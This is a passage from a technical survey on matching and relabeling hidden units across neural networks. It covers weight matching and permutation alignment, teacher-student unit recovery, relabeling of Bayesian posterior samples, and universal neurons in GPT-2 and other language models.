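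Here $\sigma$ is the assumed size of the noise, and a larger $\gamma_0$ makes new units more likely. With ten networks and $\gamma_0=1$, a unit can be matched to a global unit up to $3.2\sigma$ away if that global unit appears in all nine other networks, but only up to $0.65\sigma$ away if it appears in just one. The method therefore needs less evidence to match a global unit that has appeared in more networks. The penalty for adding a new unit grows with each one added, which keeps the global network small.

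This threshold is better justified than the 0.4 in the earlier example, but it still depends on $\sigma$ and $\gamma_0$, so the number of unmatched units is partly a result of these settings. A global unit can also take at most one unit from each network. If one network has split a unit into two pieces, one piece matches its counterpart and the other has to join a different global unit or become a new one.

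Puolamäki and Kaski's clustering of pooled components is the closest counterpart among mixture methods, but it fixes the number of clusters. *Federated Learning with Matched Averaging* (2020) treats Yurochkin and colleagues' method as a special case of a more general matching objective and extends it from fully connected networks to convolutional and recurrent ones.

### Shuffled copies

Nobody knows the right matching between two separately trained networks, so a matching algorithm can instead be tested on a network and a shuffled copy of it, for which the permutation is known. Ainsworth and colleagues did this in a handful of experiments, and weight matching recovered the permutation exactly after three or four passes over the layers.

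In *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening*, Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi (2026) tested more methods on a five-layer network with random, untrained weights and on the image classifiers VGG11 and ResNet18 with their published weights. They repeated each test with five random shuffles. Their own method works through the layers from input to output and sharpens a fractional matching into a permutation in a few steps. OT4P, an existing method, also uses fractional matchings but improves them by gradient descent. The table gives the average share of correct matches. The ranges for OT4P cover three settings of its temperature parameter.

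| Method | Untrained network | VGG11 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight matching | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Progressive alignment | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OT4P, all layers together | 100% | 99.6–99.7% | 99.3–99.5% |
| OT4P, one layer after another | 34–66% | 75–99% | 55–60% |

For VGG11, which has layers of 4,096 units, weight matching took just under three minutes when it processed the layers in random order and about ten seconds when it processed them from input to output. OT4P took about 40 minutes.

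These results show that, in practice, a program can recover the exact permutation when two networks differ only in the order of their hidden units, even though the number of permutations is enormous and the general problem is NP-hard. A shuffled copy is an easy case because the right permutation makes the distance between the two networks exactly zero, and because the inputs have the same order in both, which gives the program a fixed place to start.

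The task is so easy that an ordering constraint would also solve it. The sum of the squares of a unit's incoming weights does not depend on how the layer below is numbered. If we sort the units of every layer by this sum in both networks, the networks line up exactly, unless two units in a layer have the same sum. Sorting works poorly for mixtures because their components vary from draw to draw, but a shuffled copy has no such variation. The test can therefore expose a faulty search, as it did with the layer-by-layer version of OT4P, but it can't show whether similar weights are a good criterion for pairing units that differ.

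In the same paper, Horioka and colleagues also tested the methods on neural radiance fields, networks that store a three-dimensional scene in their weights and produce images of it. On shuffled copies, weight matching was again perfect, and OT4P restored about 99% of the units at two of its three temperatures. They then trained two networks from different seeds for each of eight scenes, matched each pair, and averaged the weights. The signal-to-noise ratio of the resulting images, where higher is better, was 6.2 decibels without matching and between 6.1 and 6.2 with OT4P. OT4P therefore didn't improve the images, despite its nearly perfect scores on the copies. Weight matching reached 11.1, progressive alignment 14.4 and activation matching 16.2. These scores rank the methods by how well the averaged networks produce images, but they don't show how many units were matched correctly.

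Horioka and colleagues also present a small numerical example in which weight matching is supposed to miss the true correspondence, but the example doesn't show that weight matching gets stuck at a poor solution. The numbering they call true scores −1 on the matching objective, while the one weight matching chooses in its first step scores 62. The two networks are not copies of each other, and nothing in their weights supports the numbering they call true.

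### Recovering the units of a known network

In a harder test, student networks learn from random starting points to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. The students have no access to the teacher's weights, but the researchers know them and can check the result against them. *Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2023) uses this setup to recover the teacher's hidden units.

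Students with as many hidden units as the teacher often fail to learn its function. For one teacher with four inputs and four hidden units, none of 20 such students reached zero error. The method therefore gives students more hidden units than the teacher, typically four times as many. These larger students learn the function much more reliably, but their extra units make a one-to-one matching with the teacher impossible.

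In a student with exactly zero error, every teacher unit appears at least once, possibly split among several units. The remaining units have no effect on the output. Some have the same incoming weights as each other and outgoing weights that cancel, and others contribute only a constant that a bias elsewhere removes. Their weights are arbitrary, so they are unlikely to look alike in two students. A unit that recurs across students is therefore probably a copy of a teacher unit. The method uses this in four steps:

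1. Train several students on the teacher's outputs until the error is as low as possible.
2. Pool the units of the first hidden layer from all the students, and cluster them by their incoming weights.
3. Discard clusters that are too small or whose members point in different directions, and keep one unit from each remaining cluster, taken from the student with the lowest error.
4. If there are more hidden layers, train new students on the output of the recovered layer and repeat. At the end, fine-tune the whole network.

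The second step closely resembles Frühwirth-Schnatter's clustering of pooled mixture components, but it doesn't require the clusters to form a permutation. Several units of one student may join the same cluster, and others may join none, so the method can handle split and superfluous units.

Martinelli and colleagues built 150 small teacher networks with 2 to 32 inputs and two, four or eight hidden units, designed to be hard to learn. Using student networks four times as wide, they recovered 118 of the teachers (79%). Of the recovered networks, 111 had exactly the right number of hidden units, and the other seven had at most four extra, which are easy to recognize as superfluous. Most failures involved teachers with many hidden units per input, whose functions the students had not fully learned.

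They also recovered teachers trained on standard image data. From a teacher with 256 hidden units trained on handwritten digits, they recovered 258 units. From a ReLU network with 64 units, they recovered about 72 when it was trained on the same digits and about 123 when it was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. In all these cases the recovered incoming weights were nearly parallel to the true ones, so the errors were mostly extra units. The abstract's figure of less than 10% extra units doesn't hold for every network. For a teacher with three hidden layers of 30 units each, the recovered layers had at most four extra units.

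Even a perfect recovery leaves a ReLU unit ambiguous. For any number $z$, max(0, $z$) = $z$ + max(0, −$z$), so a student can reverse the signs of a unit's incoming weights and bias, as long as other units supply the missing $z$. Two students can therefore have a unit with the same boundary but active on opposite sides of it. The earlier three-unit example is a special case in which the missing terms cancel, so no other units are needed.

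The teacher test is much stronger evidence than a test on a shuffled copy, because the students start from different random weights and are wider than the teacher. It shows that networks with nearly the same function can share recoverable units in practice, as the uniqueness theorems suggest, and that clustering can find these units despite unit splitting. In one of the digit experiments, five students were enough to keep the number of extra units below 10%, so the method doesn't need many training runs.

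But the students learned from the teacher's numerical outputs rather than the correct category of each image, and had to reproduce those outputs almost exactly. Even then, the deeper layers matched the teacher's weights only at errors too low to reach in practice, so the method retrains the students after recovering each layer. Networks trained separately on ordinary labels have no common teacher and usually don't compute the same function. Martinelli and colleagues also limited their experiments to small networks because training larger students to such low errors takes too much computation.

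## Relabeling posterior samples of Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network is the closest neural counterpart of a mixture model. Its draws come from one posterior, and each is a network of the same size fitted to the same data, so an analyst can try to relabel them much as Stephens relabeled mixture draws. Wiese and colleagues did this for a very small network in 2023, and argued in the same paper that anyone who only wants predictions can skip relabeling.

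### Why predictions don't need it

To predict the output $y$ for an input $x$, an analyst averages the predictions of $G$ sampled networks $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_G$:

$$p(y\mid x,\text{data})\approx\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}p(y\mid x,\theta_g).$$

Renumbering the units of a network doesn't change its term in the sum, so the draws can stay scattered over all the copies of the posterior as long as together they cover every functionally different mode, or peak. For a network with three hidden layers of 16 tanh units, each solution has at least 2.58 × 10⁵⁴ copies. Yet when Wiese and colleagues sampled such a network on a synthetic data set, its predictions had settled after 1,274 draws.

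They took each of these draws from a separate chain, because a long chain may never leave the mode where it started. The number 1,274 comes from a worst-case bound for three modes that a chain reaches with probabilities 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. The bound is very loose, since a single chain misses the rarest mode with probability 0.92 and the chance that 56 chains all miss it is below 1%. Without any relabeling, the separate chains predicted at least as well as both a single chain with the same number of draws and an ensemble of ten trained networks in 16 of 18 comparisons, which covered nine data sets and two network sizes. On yacht drag data, the larger network scored 3.31 with separate chains and 0.15 with a single chain, where higher is better.

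Relabeling matters when someone wants to interpret individual weights. Flipping the signs of all of a tanh unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged, so under a symmetric prior every incoming weight of every hidden unit has a posterior mean of zero and is positive with probability 1/2, whatever the data. Renumbering the units also leaves the output unchanged, so all the units in a layer have the same posterior distribution. These summaries therefore do not show what any particular unit does. Wiese and colleagues agree that when draws are scattered across these equivalent settings of the weights, only the uncertainty about the function can be interpreted. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns individual weights and the other concerns the function.

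Some questions about the inside of a network can also be answered without labeling its hidden units. For example, an analyst could count, in each draw, how many units respond mainly to the first input, and average the counts. In *Bayesian neural networks and dimensionality reduction*, Sen, Papamarkou and Dunson (2020) use networks that reconstruct each observation from one or two unobserved inputs. They summarize the draws by the distances between the unobserved inputs of different observations. These distances don't depend on how the hidden units are numbered.

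The distances still varied from chain to chain, because the network can stretch or rearrange its unobserved inputs and compensate with its weights. Sen and colleagues tried two remedies on 640 simulated points near a sphere, using a network with ten tanh units. The first fixes the length of the weight vector attached to each unobserved input. The second fixes the unobserved inputs of a few observations in advance, an idea adapted from the anchor points used against label switching in mixture models. The chains moved poorly with the length constraint alone or with 40 anchors alone, and they were still slow with 120 anchors. Combining the constraint with 40 anchors worked much better, though still not well. The anchors hold the inputs in place but leave the hidden units interchangeable, so this method can't identify individual units. Sen and colleagues suggested relabeling algorithms for later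 research.

### How the algorithm works

Wiese and colleagues describe each hidden unit in each draw by a vector $\phi$ containing its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. For a network with one input, one output and three hidden units, 1,000 draws give 3,000 vectors of three numbers each. The algorithm must assign each vector a sign and a label from 1 to 3, using each label once per draw. It follows Frühwirth-Schnatter's 2001 work on mixtures in finding constraints that suit the shape of the posterior instead of fixing them in advance.

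The algorithm chooses the signs first. Flipping a tanh unit turns $\phi$ into $-\phi$, so any flat boundary through the origin separates the two versions. A unit with incoming weight 2, bias −1 and outgoing weight 3 lies on one side, and its flipped version, with −2, 1 and −3, lies on the other. The algorithm keeps the vectors on one side and flips the rest.

The choice of boundary matters. Suppose a unit's incoming weight is always near 2 while its bias varies between −0.1 and 0.1. A rule that every bias must be positive would flip about half the draws and leave the incoming weight split between 2 and −2. Wiese and colleagues instead look for a boundary that stays far from all the vectors, by choosing its direction $\beta$ to minimize

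$$\tfrac12\,\beta\cdot\beta+C\sum_{\phi}\max\bigl(0,\;1-|\beta\cdot\phi|\bigr).$$

The sum penalizes vectors close to the boundary, and the constant $C$ controls how much. This is the loss of a support vector machine, a standard classifier, adapted to data without class labels. The search can end in a poor solution, so the algorithm runs it from several random starts and keeps the best result. However, the whole layer shares one boundary, and in a wide layer, with units pointing in many directions, that boundary may have to pass through some of the clusters. The relabeling methods for factor models avoid this by choosing the better sign separately for each pair they compare.

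The second step assigns the numbers:

1. Every vector starts with the arbitrary number that its unit has in its draw.
2. For each unit of a draw, the algorithm finds the 1,024 nearest vectors among all the draws. The numbers of these neighbors give the probability that the unit belongs in each position.
3. The unit with the highest probability for any position takes that position. The most confident of the remaining units chooses next, and so on until every unit has a different number.
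4. After doing this for all the draws, the algorithm repeats the procedure, 256 times in total.

No draw serves as a pivot. At first, every region of the parameter space contains a mixture of numbers. If number 2 is slightly more common in one region, more vectors there become 2s in the next round, until all the vectors in that region have that number. The result resembles the clustering of pooled mixture components, except that each draw must contribute one unit to every cluster.

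Letting the most confident unit choose first can give a worse result than solving the assignment problem. The probabilities below are invented.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Unit B | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Unit C | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Unit C takes position 3 and unit A takes position 1, which leaves position 2 for unit B. These probabilities add up to 1.66. Swapping A and B raises the total to 1.83. The Hungarian algorithm would find this better assignment and would be easy to use here. Wiese and colleagues reject exhaustive searches over permutations as too slow for networks, but that objection doesn't apply to relabeling methods that solve an assignment problem.

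In a deep network, the algorithm starts with the last hidden layer and works backward. Wiese and colleagues reason that the previous layer's output can be seen as the input to a network with a single hidden layer. But that layer's units are still ordered differently in each draw, so the algorithm compares incoming weights from different units. Weight matching handles this problem by revisiting each layer, whereas this algorithm passes through the layers only once.

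### One mode or three

Both relabeling experiments used a network with one input and a single layer of three tanh units, so each solution had 3! × 2³ = 48 copies. Each draw came from its own chain, so its units were numbered independently of those in the other draws. This makes the task harder than relabeling one long chain, where the numbering hardly ever changes, as Rügamer later found.

The first experiment used 120 training points from a noisy wave. Before relabeling, the vectors of all three units had the same distribution, with several peaks. Fixing the signs left three clusters, and the second step assigned one to each unit. The distribution of each unit's incoming weight then had a single peak, in a different place for each unit. The posterior as a whole also had a single peak, so all the sampled networks were versions of one solution. "Unit 2" now referred to the same unit in every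 draw, which made it meaningful to average its weights across draws.

For the second experiment, Wiese and colleagues used a different synthetic data set with 320 training points. Three modes remained after relabeling. They sorted the draws into three groups and plotted the functions, which gave three different explanations of the data. They attribute this to the network's limited capacity, since three units were too few to capture everything at once. Approximating the posterior around only one mode would miss the other two explanations.

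The second result is more informative about unit identity. The algorithm numbers the units from 1 to 3 in all three modes, but unit 2 in one mode may not have the same role as unit 2 in another. As with the two explanations of the galaxy data, an analyst would have to separate the modes before averaging weights, and could then interpret the units within each mode.

These experiments show that relabeling can work on a neural network almost exactly as it does on a mixture, but they are very small. The evidence consists mainly of plots, and there was no known network to check the units against. The algorithm covers only tanh units, because ReLU units can be rescaled in infinitely many ways. Wiese and colleagues call it a proof of concept, and they used their larger network, with three layers of 16 units, only for predictions. A shorter 2024 version of the paper repeats that prediction doesn't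 require relabeling the draws, but no longer lists the removal of symmetries among its contributions. Co-author Rügamer didn't use the algorithm in his 2026 study of wider networks, where split units make a one-to-one numbering inadequate anyway.

### Sorting a thousand networks

Also in 2023, Laurent and colleagues used a cruder method on a much larger scale. For each of three image tasks, they trained 1,000 networks separately and treated the results as an estimate of the posterior. The largest networks were ResNet-18s. Trained networks are not true posterior draws, because training ends at a low-error solution and doesn't visit regions in proportion to their posterior probability.

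They did prove that this procedure has the right symmetry. With the usual random starts, every numbering of the units is equally likely, because shuffling the units of a starting network and training it on the same batches of data with ordinary gradient descent gives a shuffled version of the same trained network. They expect this to hold for Adam, a widely used training method, but probably not for some optimizers that are themselves trained by machine learning.

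To remove the symmetries, they scaled the weights of each unit to length 1 and sorted the units by their first incoming weight. This is an ordering constraint and has the same weaknesses as in mixtures. When a layer has hundreds of units, many first weights lie close together, and small differences between runs change the order. Two units with the same number may have nothing in common except the rank of one weight. Laurent and colleagues had a similar problem when they sorted units by their largest weight to track their order during training. In a small network, the order changed at certain points only because the sorting rule was unstable.

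Removing the symmetries still affected their conclusions. They measured how far several low-compute approximations of the posterior were from the 1,000 trained networks. One of these, the Laplace approximation, places a bell curve around a trained network. On the image collection TinyImageNet, it was the closest of four methods that cover a single mode before the symmetries were removed, and the farthest afterward. On another collection, CIFAR-100, they combined ten approximations of each type. Removing the symmetries raised the Laplace version's distance from 0.6 to 4.3 and lowered a variational version's from 6.1 to 5.6. So which approximation looks best can depend on whether the numbering of the hidden units has been accounted for, even if prediction doesn't require it. The sorting was too crude to establish which ranking is right.

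They also compared the predictions of the 1,000 ResNet-18s for CIFAR-100 in pairs and saw no sign that any two computed nearly the same function, so no relabeling could turn one of these networks into another. Some pairs of networks with only 392 parameters were much more alike. The single mode in the first experiment of Wiese and colleagues is therefore probably typical only of very small networks, if at all.

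### Aligning approximate posteriors

Sampling the posterior of a large network takes a lot of computation, so many researchers use variational inference instead. Its common form gives each weight its own normal distribution and adjusts the means and standard deviations until the joint distribution approximates the posterior. The result usually settles around one copy of one solution, so all the networks drawn from it number their hidden units the same way. An analyst comparing two such approximations therefore needs only one permutation per layer, rather than separate permutations for each draw.

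Rossi, Singh and Hannagan (2023), in *On permutation symmetries in Bayesian neural network posteriors*, extended weight matching to this case. Let $m_k$ and $s_k$ be the means and standard deviations of all the weights of unit $k$ in the first approximation, and $m'_k$ and $s'_k$ those in the second. With one hidden layer, their method chooses the permutation $\tau$ that maximizes

$$\sum_k\left(m_k\cdot m'_{\tau(k)}+s_k\cdot s'_{\tau(k)}\right).$$

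The second term helps when units have similar means. Suppose both units of a network have a weight with mean 1, but the standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.5 in the first approximation and 0.5 and 0.1 in the second. Both orders match the means equally well. The standard deviations contribute 0.10 if we keep the order and 0.26 if we swap the units, so the method swaps them. For deeper networks, the method goes through the layers repeatedly, like ordinary weight matching.

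To test the alignment, Rossi and colleagues moved gradually from one approximation to the other, shifting every mean and standard deviation along a straight line. At each of 25 points on the way, they averaged the predictions of sampled networks. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the error along the path exceeds what one would expect from the errors at the two ends:

$$B=\max_{0\le t\le1}\Bigl\{L(t)-\bigl[(1-t)L(0)+t\,L(1)\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

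There was always a barrier without alignment. Aligning the networks removed it for fully connected networks on two image tasks and almost removed it for ResNet20, a small image classifier. Wider networks had lower barriers. Rossi and colleagues conjecture that variational solutions are generally connected in this way after accounting for permutations. They also point out that mixing the predictions of the two approximations in varying proportions would be an easier but misleading test, because it never moves the weights and so shows no barrier even without alignment.

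The standard deviations may help less in practice than in the example. In *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*, Ryum and Kang (2026) trained ResNet20s with the same settings and up to 32 times the usual width. At the two largest widths, the standard deviations varied by less than 1% within each hidden layer. In two control runs, they were almost exactly what training would have produced without any data. If all the standard deviations are equal, the second term in the sum is the same for every permutation, so only the means can distinguish the units.

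Ryum and Kang's main result is for unaligned networks. They trained six approximations at each width, joined them in three pairs, and tested two kinds of prediction along each path. One used a single network with every weight at its mean, and the other averaged the predictions of 128 sampled networks. They adjusted the confidence of the predictions at every point so that poor calibration alone couldn't create a barrier. As width increased, the barrier for the mean network fell, but the barrier for the averaged predictions stayed high.

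This happens because, at the midpoint between the two networks, each weight matrix is the average of the two networks' matrices, and the activations are also a blend. In a wide network, each network's half of the matrix responds almost only to the part of the blend that comes from the same network. In the idealized case, the layer then passes on a quarter of the usual signal energy while the random variation of the sampled weights stays the same, so the noise is four times as strong relative to the signal. The measured factors were 3.94 and 3.81 at the two largest widths. Halving the weights' standard deviations at the midpoint, and reducing them by less toward the ends, removed most of the barrier.

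This makes a low loss barrier weaker evidence that the right units have been paired. In these wide, unaligned networks, units with the same number have no particular relation to each other. Ryum and Kang measured the overlap between the activations of each pair of networks, where 1 means identical, and found a median of 0.04. The mean networks could still be joined with little rise in error, apparently because the average of two wide networks has room for both side by side.

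The averaged predictions are a stricter test, and the aligned networks of Rossi and colleagues passed it. Going by Ryum and Kang's explanation, they may have passed because alignment makes the two networks' matrices and activations similar, so the signal no longer weakens halfway between them. Ryum and Kang didn't test this. Shrinking the standard deviations removes most of the barrier without matching any units, so even the stricter test can't replace a direct comparison of the units.

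## Individual neurons in separately trained networks

The most direct way to compare units is to run two trained networks on the same inputs, record every hidden unit's activations, and find the most strongly correlated unit in the other network for each one. In language models that differ only in their random seed, researchers have found close counterparts for a few percent of the units. These units are unusually easy to interpret. The low percentage depends heavily on what counts as a match.

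### Models from different families

In the largest recent study, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) compared models that differ in more than their random seed. They paired language models of similar size from different families, such as Pythia and OPT, with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They ran both models in each pair on about 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and correlated every unit of one model with every unit of the other, in any layer. They matched two units only if each was the other's most similar unit, and they call the matched units Rosetta Neurons.

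In the earlier table of invented similarities, this rule would keep only the pair A1 and B1. Leaving A3 unmatched is an improvement on one-to-one matching, but the rule would also leave A2 unmatched, although A2's similarity to B1 is 0.93 and it may be half of a split unit. The rule also sets no minimum similarity, so the most similar pair in two networks always counts as a match, even if its similarity is low.

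The number of matches grew with model size, but more slowly than the number of units $N$, roughly in proportion to $N^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.7. When $\alpha$ is 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has about four times as many matches, so the share of units with a match falls by about 60%. Image models followed the same pattern. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number showed no trend with size, so having more candidates doesn't explain the growth.

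Dravid and colleagues explain it with a model in which a network has more features to represent than units, where a feature is any property of the input that helps prediction. The feature of rank $r$ has importance $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta>1$, and $s_r$ measures how cleanly a single unit isolates it. Training is assumed to maximize

$$\sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r)$$

while the sum of all $s_r$ stays within a budget proportional to $N$. The solution is $s_r=(r_0/r)^{\beta}-1$ up to a cutoff rank $r_0$, and zero beyond it. With $\beta=2$ and $r_0=10$, for example, the first feature has a score of 99, the fifth a score of 3, and the tenth a score of 0. Moving the cutoff outward uses up a budget that grows roughly as $r_0^{\beta}$, so twice as many cleanly isolated features require about four times as many units. If only those features produce recurring units, the number of matches grows as $N^{1/\beta}$.

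Some value of $\beta$ fits any exponent below 1, so the growth rate alone only weakly supports this model. The model also predicts that recurring units become more selective as networks grow, while the rest remain mixtures of many features. To test this, Dravid and colleagues measured how strongly each unit's outgoing weights favor a small set of words. In the Pythia models, this selectivity rose with size for the matched units and stayed near zero for the others.

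They also tested how well single units could pick out JavaScript from code in several languages. A matched unit had an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no errors. An unmatched unit that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, little better than the 0.06 for random selection. The difference is large, but it comes from one unit of each kind.

### Five training runs of GPT-2

Models from different families differ in architecture and training data as well as random seed. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of the seed by using replications of GPT-2 in two sizes, with each size trained from five seeds on the same data. They recorded activations on 100 million tokens. They assumed that changing the seed is the smallest possible change between two models, so larger changes should leave even fewer units in common.

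For each unit of one network, they found its highest correlation with any unit in each of the other four. This number is hard to interpret by itself. Two layers can contain the same information without having any units in common, and the best of tens of thousands of candidates may still correlate fairly well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore multiplied the activations of each layer in the other networks by a random matrix, which approximately rotates the layer. The rotated layer contains the same information, but each of its coordinates is an arbitrary mixture of units. The excess correlation of unit $i$ is

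$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)}-\max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\right),$$

where $\rho_{ij}^{(m)}$ is its correlation with unit $j$ of network $m$, and $\bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}$ is its correlation with coordinate $j$ of the rotated version.

In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 units (1.3%) had an excess correlation above 0.5. Gurnee and colleagues call these units universal. One-to-one matching couldn't raise this share, because it never gives a unit a more similar partner than its best match. A relabeling algorithm applied to these networks would pair every unit, but at least 98.7% of the units would still not exceed the 0.5 threshold.

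A unit with a good counterpart in one of the other networks usually had one in all of them. For each universal unit, the best correlation found in each of the four other networks varied little, with an average gap of 0.105 between the highest and lowest. The most similar units tended to lie at similar depths, which supports matching networks layer by layer.

The share of universal units varied between models in a way that is hard to explain. It was 1.26% in Pythia-160M but 4.16% in the small GPT-2, which has about as many units. The small GPT-2 also has more universal units (roughly 1,530) than the medium one, although Dravid and colleagues found that the number of recurring units grows with model size. The two studies use different criteria. Dravid and colleagues required only that two units be each other's best match, while the GPT-2 study required a large gap over a rotated layer.

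Universal units usually have larger weights than other units in the same layer, which suggests that they are important, since training penalized large weights. They have strongly negative biases, so they are inactive on most tokens and occasionally very active. Many have clear interpretations. One activates almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma, another activates in medical text, and a third makes the model less likely to predict numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years.

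A later study, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal units appeared early and became more numerous, especially in deeper layers. More than 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints. Switching off universal units made the models' predictions significantly worse.

### What a low share leaves open

The remaining 98.7% of the units in the medium GPT-2 aren't necessarily noise. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled threshold for calling a unit universal. Subtracting the baseline can also rank a unit below one with a lower best correlation. A unit with a best correlation of 0.75 and a baseline of 0.20 has an excess of 0.55 and passes. A unit with 0.90 and 0.45 has a closer counterpart but an excess of only 0.45, so it fails. Because a correlation can't exceed 1, a unit with a baseline above 0.5 would fail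 even if every other network contained an exact copy of it.

A unit can also fail because another network divides the same function differently among its units. Suppose one network has a unit that switches on whenever a text mentions a car, while another has separate units for four equally common kinds of car. If cars are rare, the general unit's correlation with each specific unit is just under 0.5, so it can't pass, although the sum of the four matches it perfectly. With $k$ such units, the correlation is about $1/\sqrt{k}$. In the unit splitting described earlier, by contrast, the pieces have parallel incoming weights, so they are active on exactly the same inputs and are easy to match by correlation.

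Correlation can also be low for units that agree on strong but rare activations. Suppose that two units in different networks both reach an activation of 10 on the same tokens, and otherwise fluctuate independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the strong activations occur on one token in 100, the units' correlation is 0.80. If they occur on one token in 10,000, it is only 0.04, although the units still agree on every strong activation. This matters because strong activations seem to account for most of a network's performance. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of unit activations in a language model, its loss rose by only 2.9%.

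But rare activations probably don't account for most of the unmatched units in GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues measured kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher for values with rare extremes. Before the nonlinear function was applied, the non-universal units usually had a kurtosis of about 3. The example unit that is strongly active on one token in 10,000 would have a kurtosis of about 18. Most non-universal units vary smoothly around an average, as expected from a mixture of many weak influences. Such a mixture can still be useful to the network, but there is little reason to expect another run to reproduce it in a single unit.

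### Four image classifiers

The idea that networks divide the same job among different numbers of units goes back at least to *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015). Li and colleagues trained four networks based on AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, from different seeds. The networks were almost equally accurate, scoring between 58.65% and 58.84% on the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos. Li and colleagues then correlated the units of each layer over the same images.

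They paired the units in two ways, by one-to-one matching and by best-match pairing. In the first layer, which has 96 units, the best-match correlations ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1. Both methods chose the same partner for most units, particularly those with close counterparts. When the methods disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. On average, the matches were closest in the first layer and weakest in the fourth of the five convolutional layers.

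Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units for human faces where another uses five. One-to-one matching can then pair five of the six sensibly, but it matches the sixth to an almost unrelated unit. The two groups may still span the same subspace, meaning that weighted sums of either group can produce the same set of activation patterns. Li and colleagues also predicted the activations of units in one network from a few units in the other. They concluded that the networks share low-dimensional subspaces but not the individual units that span them.

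The choice of similarity measure made little difference. When Li and colleagues replaced correlation with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

If shared subspaces were the full explanation, comparing groups of units should reveal much more agreement than comparing single units. Liwei Wang and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in 2018, counting two groups as a match if weighted sums of each group's units could closely reproduce every unit in the other. This definition covers the face example because the two groups may differ in size. Yet Gurnee and colleagues quote them as finding that networks with different starting points "exhibit very low similarity." So allowing groups didn't restore the correspondence, at least by this strict definition.

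### Readable units may not recur

Claims from late 2026 that most hidden units are understandable may seem to contradict these results. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from October, counted a unit's positive and negative activations as separate poles. It estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related ones. In November, Shone and Dunlap found that a unit contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

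Both results concern how well someone can describe a unit within one model, and neither comes from comparing seeds. A unit can be easy to describe in one network without having a counterpart in another. Cammarata's work on image models suggests how this could happen. He trained versions of one network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that a small network might have one unit for many kinds of car, while a larger one has units for specific cars. If kinds of object were also divided among the units differently in two networks of the same size, all the units could be easy to describe and many would still fail the correlation test. This is only a conjecture, since his networks differed in size.

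Cammarata's account conflicts with Dravid and colleagues' explanation of unmatched units. In their model, these units are mixtures produced by superposition, in which a network with too few units packs unrelated features into the same ones. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, and that most apparent mixtures are related extensions of one concept. Comparing networks trained from different seeds could help settle this. If a few related units in one network can together predict an unmatched unit in the other, the two runs have probably divided a concept differently. If the prediction takes many unrelated units, superposition is more likely.

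*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the units of AlexNet with principal components, the directions in which a layer's activations vary most. The principal components gave more complete and more interpretable explanations. They also don't depend on how the units are numbered.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) examines how many units a model needs for each token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. Across 23 open models, larger ones generally needed more units but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose about twentyfold. Carrying a unit-level explanation over to another training run would therefore require finding counterparts for more units in a larger model. The results of Dravid and colleagues suggest that a smaller share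 of a larger model's units have counterparts.

Shone and Dunlap also found that a unit's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers of a model. This makes units at different depths easier to compare, but only within that model. Another training run can rotate the whole residual stream, so the same outgoing weights may mean something different in the resulting model. Comparing outgoing weights with the model's own vectors for each word, as Dravid and colleagues did, avoids this problem because a rotation changes both in the same way.

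### Comparing inputs instead of units

Mixture analysts can avoid labels by asking how often two observations belong to the same component. With networks, researchers can similarly ask how alike two inputs look to a layer. The inner product of the layer's activations on inputs $i$ and $j$ is a sum over all units, so their order doesn't matter. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), one of the most common measures of this kind, first subtracts each unit's mean activation. It then puts the inner products for all pairs of inputs into a table $K$ for each network and compares the tables:

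$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K^A_{ij}K^B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(K^A_{ij})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(K^B_{ij})^2}}.$$

The result is 1 if the two tables are proportional. A small example is a layer with two units whose activations on four inputs are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The table compares this layer with three altered copies.

| Change to the copy | CKA | Best correlation for each original unit |
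|---|---|---|
| Swap the two units | 1 | 1 |
| Rotate the activations by 45 degrees | 1 | 0.71 |
| Multiply the first unit's activations by 10 | 0.71 | 1 |

The rotation leaves CKA unchanged, although neither original unit remains. The effect on individual units is much larger in wide layers. A random rotation of 4,096 uncorrelated units with equal variance would lower the typical best correlation between an original unit and a rotated one to about 0.06, and CKA would still be 1. Two training runs can therefore have a high CKA without having any units in common.

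The last row shows the opposite error. If the units are ReLUs, dividing the first unit's outgoing weights by 10 makes the altered network compute the same function as the original, yet CKA falls to 0.71. Renumbering the units doesn't change CKA, but other symmetries of a network can, so a low value doesn't prove that two networks work differently.

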